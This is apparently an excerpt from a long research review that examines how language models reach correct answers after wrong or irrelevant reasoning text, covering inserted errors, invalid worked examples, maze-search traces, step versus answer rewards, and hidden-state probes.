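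The gap could be too small because some of the "wrong" steps were right. In the paper's main example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The "wrong" step says that 500 plus the original number is 12 less than nine times the original, which is what the problem states. The researchers describe checking the paraphrases but not the wrong steps. Inserting false facts gave results in the same direction, though, and the false fact in this example is actually false.

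Averages also hide some large failures. EXAONE-Deep-32B was right at least 99% of the time after an early wrong step or false fact, but only 49% of the time after an early off-topic opening. On a separate set of logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, but the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

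### The cost of recovery

The inserted steps changed how much the models wrote, which suggests that the models did not ignore them. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer, not counting the inserted text, while a correct step changed its length by −0.3% to 14%. Each of the eight wrote more after a wrong step than after a correct one. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces about five times as long after either kind of step, so its extra length was not a reaction to the error.

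Inserting Wikipedia text lengthened the trace more than any other change. On average across the models, it more than tripled the trace's length, but two models account for much of this increase. The median increase was 158%.

von Recum and colleagues also counted sentences that express doubt about the preceding reasoning, such as "Wait, no." These made up 15.3% of sentences in untouched traces. The share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. So these models often did notice the inserted text, which makes their recoveries unlike most of those by Claude 3 Opus.

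A model can notice a change in its reasoning without detecting an error. After one correct step, a model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on to confirm the step. Off-topic text can also prompt doubt, even when it contains no mathematical mistake. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer, so expressing it didn't ensure recovery.

### Why a paraphrase can do more harm than an error

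Paraphrasing the reasoning trace did the most consistent damage of any change, even though it was supposed to preserve the trace's meaning. It also shortened the trace by 22% to 62% for seven of the nine models. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and was only 7.6% in the text the models wrote next.

The researchers suggest that paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt, and that the models then continue in the same assertive style and check their work less. This is plausible, but paraphrasing can also lose detail, and GPT-5.1 judged that 7% of the mathematics paraphrases were not equivalent to the originals.

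A more direct test was to add the word "Wait" after each change. On the logic problems, this raised the majority score by 3 percentage points after early paraphrasing and by 0.2 points after late paraphrasing. The gain was 20.5 points after off-topic openings inserted early, but only about one point after early wrong steps and false facts, where the models had little room to improve. A prompt to reconsider may be most useful to a model that has lost track of the question.

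Paraphrasing had much less effect in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with reworded traces as with the originals. Their assistant wrote about four sentences per question and had no special training in long reasoning, so it may have done little self-checking that paraphrasing could disrupt. Neither study deliberately made the traces false when rewording them, so a changed answer is evidence that a model is sensitive to its trace, but not necessarily that it depends on the trace's accuracy.

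### Right answers after a trace that stays wrong

In the experiments above, the model could repair an error before finishing its trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separated the conclusion of the trace from the final answer. For each question, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B then continued the trace.

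On GSM8K, the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in the trace but gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. In the paper's example, the error leads to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gives the correct answer, $18. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error more often, in 42.7% of cases, and gave a correct answer after a wrong trace in 20.1%. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, it explicitly corrected the error in 81.9% of cases and gave a correct answer after a wrong trace in 10.8%.

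Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or ignored the trace. The models still recovered on new problems in the style of GSM8K, which is good evidence against memorisation as the whole explanation. They also recovered when the researchers hid the question, and when the researchers made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Phan and colleagues conclude that the models were not bypassing the trace.

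The test with the hidden question shows that the trace contained enough information for some recoveries, but it doesn't show that the model followed the trace's reasoning. A line such as 3 + 4 = 6 still contains the 3 and the 4, so a model could take those numbers and solve the problem again. It could even do this in writing, since models of this kind often write a short solution after the trace. Someone who read only the trace would then see the error but miss the correction.

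### How inserted errors differ from a model's own

Other recent experiments with inserted errors found larger losses in accuracy than von Recum and colleagues did. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically reduced accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, although it had no effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is far larger than any of the nine models von Recum and colleagues tested. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports meaningful losses for every model tested except DeepSeek-R1. In the same study, models without special training in reasoning also recovered from errors, sometimes openly and sometimes silently. The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that even their smallest model had solved.

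A model that often recovers from inserted errors also may not recover as often from its own. An inserted error interrupts reasoning that was going well, on a question that the model may find easy. The inserted text may be something the model would be unlikely to write, which could make the error easier to detect. Yee and colleagues looked at 74 traces in which GPT-4 had gone wrong on its own, and only seven contained calculation errors like the ones they had inserted.

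The models tested by Phan and colleagues recovered far less often from their own mistakes. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion in 1.9% of its unedited traces, the highest rate of the four models. Its reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of traces, so it recovered from about 11% of those, still well below 55%. Question difficulty could explain much of the gap, because a model's own errors tend to occur on questions it can't solve reliably.

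Making the inserted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a wide range of errors that a model might plausibly make, but training on them did not teach models to correct their own. A fairer test of recovery would take the occasional wrong traces that a model produces on questions it usually gets right, and have the model continue each one from just after the first mistake.

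Most of the recent evidence comes from open-weight models. Companies that offer closed models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning trace. An experimenter can put an incorrect step in the user's message instead, but then the model may treat it as someone else's mistake.

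## Models trained or prompted with wrong reasoning

Models can also encounter wrong reasoning in the worked examples in a prompt or in their training data. If a model learns equally well from right and wrong reasoning, then something other than correct steps makes these examples useful.

### Invalid worked examples

In 2022, people usually got a language model to write a reasoning trace by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the working in these examples so that it no longer justified the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid working adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35, leaving 39. The invalid working subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer.

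The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K math problems. The first two models are from OpenAI and the other two from Google.

| Model | Examples without working | Valid working | Invalid working | Irrelevant working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 16.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

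Wang and colleagues conclude that examples with invalid reasoning retain over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. The model text-davinci-002 scored 48.5% with valid examples and 39.5% with invalid ones, which is 81% as high. But it scored 15.4% without any working, so invalid examples kept 73% of the gain from valid ones (24.1 of 33.1 points). The nine-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, because the model solved 134 of the 800 problems only with valid examples and 62 only with invalid ones. Flan-PaLM, which had already trained on arithmetic with worked reasoning, scored no lower with invalid examples.

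When text-davinci-002 reached the right answer after being shown examples of invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always valid. The experiment therefore produced few cases of right answers after wrong reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly prompted it to write out relevant steps in order.

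The irrelevant examples used the names and numbers of a different problem, and text-davinci-002 often wrote about a different problem too. These examples also gave the wrong final answer. The example for Leah's problem gave 21, which is the answer to the substituted problem. When the researchers replaced only the wording and kept the original numbers and answer, accuracy was 32.8%. The low scores in the last column may therefore be partly due to examples that answered the wrong question.

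Critics objected that these results covered only a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people. On average, prompts whose examples contained invalid reasoning worked almost as well as prompts with valid reasoning, and better than prompts whose examples had no reasoning. The researchers tested only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and scored only its final answers, so it isn't clear whether the reasoning Codex generated was valid.

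They also found that at least three of the published "valid" prompts for these tasks already contained mistakes. One had −41 × −3 = (−61) × (−3) = 123, where the answer is right but the middle expression is wrong.

### Mazes and a program that checks every step

A model trained on a large part of the internet has already processed plenty of correct reasoning before it is given an invalid example. To avoid this, in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a single task. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens.

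The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, where each cell is free or a wall. A path, which the researchers call a plan, is correct if it moves between adjacent free cells and ends at the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

The reasoning traces are records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it considers, A\* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) estimates the number still needed, by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A\* keeps an open list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f off that list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours, until it closes the goal. Each line of the trace creates or closes one cell and gives its coordinates and the two costs.

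A program can replay such a trace and check every line. It rejects the trace if any line is malformed, or if the trace enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. A trace is valid if it passes these checks, reaches the goal, and implies the same path as the model's plan.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two free cells. Another was trained on 500,000 mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier model of this kind. The Searchformer-style mazes have walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid, so they can contain loops.

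### How closely valid traces go with correct plans

The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans came after valid traces. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of new mazes of its own type, and 81.1% of its correct plans came after valid traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if trace validity reliably predicted correct plans, every correct plan would follow a valid trace. But the share of correct plans with valid traces doesn't show how often valid or invalid traces lead to correct plans.

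Their appendix allows a rough estimate of the other two rates for the Wilson model. Across five types of maze, with 1,000 mazes of each, 2,130 of its traces passed every check. About 96% to 98% of these ended in a correct plan. On the three types that the model could solve at all, only about 10% to 15% of invalid traces did. (The ranges reflect small differences between two sets of figures in the paper.)

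The first of these rates is high partly by definition, because the checker rejects any trace that implies a different path from the plan. In another 412 responses, the search obeyed the rules but the plan did not match it. If these count as valid, about 80% to 85% of valid searches ended in a correct plan. The association is still strong, although maze difficulty could produce some of it. The 412 mismatches also show that the model did not always take its plan from its search.

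The association weakened on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

| Length of the A\* trace, in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
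| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The 51.8% rests on only 81 correct plans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 63%. Validity is also all-or-nothing. If each operation in a trace has the same independent chance ε of being wrong, a trace with n operations is valid with probability

(1 − ε)^n

At about five tokens per operation, a trace of 4,250 tokens has around 850 operations. One error per 1,250 operations would make about half of such traces invalid, so an "invalid" trace may be almost entirely correct. Length explains only part of the decline. The model also made more errors per operation on the harder mazes, since the 87.9% in the second row corresponds to roughly one error per 3,500 operations.

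The checker's reports don't show how serious the errors are. The checker records only the first error in each trace, because a single mistake can make many later lines invalid. A trace that omits one line about a dead end and a trace of a search through the wrong maze both count as failures.

### Training on traces from other mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data to test whether correct traces are necessary. Each maze kept its correct plan but received the A\* trace of another maze. These traces recorded real searches, with the right format and legal operations, but were unrelated to the mazes they were paired with.

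The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also make mazes without loops, while the drunkard's walk makes cave-like ones with open chambers.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
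| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces. Their first error was usually to close a cell that wasn't on the open list, as one would expect from a search that starts in the wrong place. Yet the Wilson model trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces, and far better than the model trained on plans alone.

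The 3.4-point advantage of swapped traces on Wilson mazes is weak evidence that they help. It is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 test mazes, and retraining the same model from a different random start can change the score by more. When the researchers retrained the Searchformer-style models this way, scores on the kind of maze those models were trained on rose from 56.2% to 64.9% with correct traces and fell from 89.1% to 86.8% with swapped traces. Swapped traces therefore kept a large advantage on those mazes, though it shrank from 33 points to 22. Training on a different shuffle of the traces gave 86.4%.

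These models therefore benefited from training on traces even when the traces were about the wrong maze. Some other property of the traces must have helped, just as some models benefit from writing meaningless filler tokens.

Despite this result, a model trained on correct traces may still use them, because one model's success with a strategy is not evidence that another model uses it. A swapped trace contains no information about the path, so a model trained on swapped traces can only learn to find the path from the maze itself, which corresponds to the skip-step strategy in the toy arithmetic task. A model trained on correct traces can learn either that strategy or the stepwise one, which is to read the path off the trace.

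The large gap on Searchformer-style mazes might even have arisen because the model trained on correct traces depended on them. If it derived its plan from a long trace, one mistake in the trace could make the plan wrong, whereas an irrelevant trace couldn't mislead a model that had learned not to use it. One test would be to replace a trace written by the model trained on correct traces with one from another maze and see whether the plan changes. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report this test.

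The researchers trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was highest when the traces were all correct or all swapped. It fell to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters. The researchers infer that consistency matters more than correctness. The results also fit the two strategies, since a model can't rely on a trace that is for the wrong maze half the time, but loses useful information if it ignores the trace.

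When half the traces were swapped, 81.2% of the correct plans still came after valid traces. A relevant trace may have made a correct plan more likely. Alternatively, the model may simply have written relevant traces more often, because they are easier to predict from the maze than random ones.

### Reinforcement learning for correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The models generated a group of 16 responses to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward depended on the plan and not on the trace.

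| Model, tested on its own type of maze | Correct plans, before → after | Valid traces among correct plans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third row, the share of mazes with a correct plan and a valid trace fell from 45.6% to 38.7%, while the share with a correct plan and an invalid trace rose from 10.6% to 50.4%. The entire gain in correct plans therefore came from mazes with invalid traces. The Wilson model improved without a drop in correct plans with valid traces, so the results support the paper's more cautious statement that this training does not consistently improve validity better than they support the abstract's claim of no improvement.

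The types of errors the Searchformer-style model made also changed. Across all test mazes, the share of responses whose first error was a malformed line fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. The model may have learned to skip some of the record-keeping, in which case its traces could still have contained useful information about the maze, or it may have stopped using the trace. Counting first errors can't distinguish between these possibilities.

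The researchers make a similar case from the length of traces. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model's traces were longer when the A\* search was longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match in order). On Searchformer-style mazes, the correlation was 0.02, which suggests that the model had not learned A\* in a way that carries over to new types of maze. But the model solved none of those mazes, so the near-zero correlation is weak evidence about the traces that precede correct plans.

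### Cases where wrong traces did harm

The results were different when Valmeekam and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) an existing model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written out in English.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
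| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained on correct traces on all five types of maze, with a gap of 23 points on depth-first mazes. It also did worse than the model trained on plans alone on four of the five. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with their main finding because the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the untrained one. But most of that improvement came from training on the plans. Compared with plans alone, swapped traces did not help and sometimes hurt, while correct traces helped on depth-first mazes and slightly on Searchformer-style ones.

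Accuracy with plans alone was so high on Wilson and Kruskal mazes that traces could add almost nothing. The researchers suspect that Qwen3-8B had seen maze problems before and only needed to learn the format. Whatever the reason, the success of swapped traces in small models trained from scratch doesn't carry over reliably to a larger, pre-trained one.

A companion study on question answering, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), also gives mixed results. Each question comes with a text, and each trace first classifies the question and then quotes the relevant facts. For example, one question asks who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong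 trace gives another relation and another employer, but the training example still ends with the correct answer, the museum.

The researchers fine-tuned models on answers alone, on answers with correct reasoning traces, and on answers with wrong reasoning traces. CoTemp QA contains questions about overlapping periods, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning puzzles.

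| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

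Wrong traces gave higher scores than correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and one of those differences was three questions out of 376. Correct traces gave higher scores in the other four, by between 2.7 and 8.2 points. Bhambri and colleagues take the result for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to confirm that their conclusions extend to larger models, but wrong traces gave the lowest of the three scores in that test.

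The comparison with answers alone reveals a more serious problem with the experiment as a test of what makes traces useful. Correct traces lowered accuracy in five of the seven rows and made almost no difference in a sixth. Where correct traces don't help, comparing them with wrong ones can't show whether the benefit of a trace depends on its being correct. Answering directly may have been easier for the fine-tuned models than classifying and quoting first.

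It is also unclear how wrong the wrong traces were. On CoTemp, the smaller Llama model quoted the relevant fact 73.6% of the time after training on wrong traces and 79.4% after training on correct ones. On MARCO, both models did better at this step after training on wrong traces. Either the models did not learn to quote irrelevant text or the scoring was lenient. In both cases, the two kinds of trace differed less in accuracy than their labels suggest.

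Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers were statistically independent. They found no significant association for two models and concluded that correct traces and correct answers are independent. A non-significant result can't establish independence, and they ran the test only on models trained with wrong traces, where an association would be least likely.

The researchers also compared how well traces worked as training data with how readable people found them. On CoTemp, training on DeepSeek-R1 traces gave higher accuracy than training on summaries, explanations or the correct two-step traces for every model except Qwen3-8B. People rated the R1 traces least clear, at around 3.4 out of 5, while the two-step traces scored between 4.5 and 4.9. This is good evidence that the easiest traces to read aren't always the best to train on. It is only weak evidence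 on how the accuracy of traces affects training, because the R1 traces were also much longer and the researchers did not check their steps.

### The case against calling it reasoning

The maze and question-answering studies come from the same group at Arizona State University. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use both in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, to argue that "reasoning trace" is a misleading name. They point out that a model that writes "aha" may just be imitating how people write about their discoveries. They advise checking the answer itself, and cite another of the group's studies, in which traces and summaries made people trust a model's answers more whether or not the answers were right.

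Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that intermediate text improves answers and that people may sometimes interpret it correctly, but they deny that users can count on interpreting it correctly.

The evidence they collect supports the claim that a model can give accurate answers without accurate traces, but it is less convincing on how often this happens in models with ordinary training. They report that wrong traces outperformed correct ones in the question-answering study, but don't mention the four comparisons where this did not happen. They also cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, in which a model improved after training on mathematics with mostly incorrect operations. The improvement they describe is over the untrained model, which is the same weak comparison as with Qwen3-8B. They also cite Dualformer, a maze model trained on A\* traces with steps removed,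 but such traces can still contain a lot of true information about the maze.

### Rewarding answers or steps

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that developers could train models only for accurate answers and let the reasoning traces become unreadable. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had earlier compared training that rewards only the final answer with training that also uses judgements of each step. Models trained either way made similar numbers of mistakes in their final answers, and rewarding only the final answer required fewer human labels.

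The difference was in the reasoning, where the best results cut the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The researchers found that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, was useful for achieving this. So in mathematics, as in the mazes, a model's answers could become more accurate without its reasoning improving to match. Unlike in the experiments with swapped traces, though, sounder steps did not reduce the share of right answers. The same was true when Pham and colleagues rewarded supported steps.

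OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model, which scores a model's solutions, picked out right answers much more reliably when it was trained on judgements of steps than when it was trained only on final answers. OpenAI tested this in mathematics and cautions that the result may not extend to other subjects.

Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding final answers when they can be checked reliably and completely, as a path through a maze can, and rewarding reasoning steps in most other cases. In education, for example, they say the steps matter in their own right, because a correct answer with a wrong explanation may teach a student the wrong method.

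## Explanations for right answers after wrong text

A model can reach a right answer after wrong text in at least six ways. Several can operate at once, but each predicts a different result when an experimenter changes the text.

### Extra attempts and a reliable check

Every revision in a loop is another attempt at the question. If an outside check reliably recognises a right answer and then ends the loop, the score can rise even when all the feedback is false. If this explanation is right, feedback should do no better than the same number of independent samples, and the gain should vanish if only one attempt counts. GPT-4's results on graph colouring fit this explanation well, since 15 samples did as well as 15 rounds of feedback. The Blocksworld results count against it, because feedback that named the first error helped far more than extra samples did.

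A reasoning trace can also contain several attempts, so some of its wrong text may consist of answers the model later dropped. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) split the traces of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wherever it wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively". This produced 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 problems from the MATH dataset, or about seven per problem. Roughly three-quarters were right, so many must have repeated an earlier answer.

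These attempts are not independent either. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer at once, to see which answer it would give at that point. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same MATH problem twice, the two traces typically shared most of their temporary answers (the number shared, divided by the number of distinct answers across both, had a median of 0.71). If separate loops also return to the same few wrong answers, that would help explain why further attempts soon stop raising the score.

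### The verdict without the diagnosis

Feedback with a false diagnosis can still contain a true verdict that the draft is wrong, and the model may need nothing more. Suppose it answers the pencil problem with 27 on 60% of attempts, 29 on 30%, and something else on 10%. If it rules out 29 and is otherwise unchanged, its chance of answering 27 rises to 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%. In general, if p is the chance of the right answer and w is the chance of the rejected one, the new chance is

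p / (1 − w)

The gain is largest when the model has one favourite wrong answer.

If this mechanism is at work, a single revision should be more accurate than a single fresh answer, which extra attempts alone would not explain. Telling the model "that is wrong" should help as much as a detailed diagnosis, whether the diagnosis is true or false, and should do harm when the draft is right. The explanation fails if the model keeps returning to rejected answers, as models often did on GPQA, or if an accurate diagnosis helps much more than the verdict alone. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gained about a third as much from the verdict alone as from an explanation of the fix.

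### The right place and the wrong fix

Feedback can also be partly right, as when a critic correctly locates the error in the pencil draft's multiplication but gives the wrong product. A model may use this feedback only to locate the error and redo the multiplication, or it may copy the wrong product.

If feedback helps by pointing to the error, feedback that names the right place should work better than feedback that names the wrong one, even when its proposed fix is false. Equal success with either place would count against this explanation, as would answers that follow the false fix. The audit of Self-Refine is consistent with the explanation, since a third of the successful revisions came after "partially incorrect" feedback, but the audit doesn't record which part was correct. None of the feedback experiments described so far varies the place and the fix separately. In graph colouring,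 pointing GPT-4 to a real conflict helped no more than telling it only whether its answer was correct, which is some evidence against the explanation, at least for that task.

### Solving the question afresh

A model may also ignore the draft and solve the question again, using knowledge or computation that never appears in the text, as in many cases of silent recovery. If this explanation is right, the model should be able to answer without written working, and changing a number in the draft should not change its answer.

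Without writing any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solves about half of the math problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, according to Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 estimated them itself, but the pencil problem is much easier than a 3.5-minute problem. Outside mathematics and logic, written reasoning often improves accuracy very little. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, reports almost identical accuracy with and without it on the MMLU exam questions, unless the question or the response contains an equals sign.

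### Probing for answer correctness

Researchers can look for unwritten knowledge in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They usually train a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact from a hidden state.

Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was right. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found the answer in each stretch of reasoning and marked it right or wrong. The probe received the hidden state e from the last layer at the end of that stretch, and computed

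p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Many of the best probes needed no middle layer, so a single weighted sum of the hidden state was enough.

The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on three sets of math problems and one set of logic questions, KnowLogic.

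| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes worked fairly well in mathematics, but those trained on mathematics transferred poorly to logic. One of the larger models reached an AUC above 0.9 on AIME, though on only 104 intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues state that every probe scored above 0.7 on its own kind of question, but the score for logic was 0.67.

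They also probed hidden states from before the model had written the intermediate answer. The probe's accuracy on MATH was about 65% a tenth of the way through the stretch of reasoning, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a program that always predicted "right" would score about 77%, the share of intermediate answers that were right. The AUC is a fairer measure because it doesn't reward that strategy.

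A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the same information. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe's own weights on labelled answers, and later steps of the model may not use the hidden state in the same way. Question difficulty could also be a confounder, since a probe that recognised easy questions would get a good AUC without detecting any errors. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help rule this out.

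Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model makes full use of the information when deciding how long to reason. They stopped it as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85. This saved 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a slightly lower threshold, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with only about 82.5% when they stopped the model at the same length after a fixed number of intermediate answers. So the probe was useful for deciding when to stop, and the model often kept reasoning past that point.

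This is indirect evidence about right answers after wrong text. A model could reject its written answer if it had internal information that the answer was wrong. But the probe predicts whether a written answer is right, not what the right answer is, so it can't show that the model had solved the question from scratch.

### Answers formed before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's final answer in its hidden state before it had written any reasoning. They asked five models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) four kinds of yes-or-no question and took the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their probe is the average hidden state when the model went on to answer "yes" minus the average when it went on to answer "no". On new questions, they measured how closely the hidden state pointed in that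 direction.

The final answer was easiest to predict on tasks where the model least needed written reasoning. The AUC for predicting it was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

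To test whether the models use this information, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" direction to the hidden states while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion. These reversals are good evidence that the direction influences the output. But the change applied throughout the reasoning, so the false statement about Messi may itself have led to the wrong answer. The test therefore can't show that the model had settled its answer beforehand.

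Their other tests show that wrong text can still change an answer that a model reaches early. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of right answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on anachronisms, where reasoning helped little, inserting reasoning that implied the opposite answer reversed more than half of the answers for every model. To answer correctly after wrong text, a model therefore has to solve the question afresh and also give its own solution instead of the one in the text.

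Larger models show a similar difference between tasks. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) trained probes to predict the final choices of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from incomplete reasoning, and asked another model to infer the same choices from the text alone. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes were accurate from the start, well before the text indicated a choice. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text. The difference between the two sets was smaller for GPT-OSS.

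A probe that seems to detect a decision may instead detect the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to detect the candidate Qwen3.5-4B was about to name and another to detect its final answer, using logic puzzles the model solved 98.7% of the time. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the first probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. The second identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance, but this rose to 85.7% one token before the model wrote its answer in the conclusion. These results show no sign that the model chose its answer early on these puzzles. With a different model and probe on MMLU, however, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate, in line with the findings of Boppana and colleagues.

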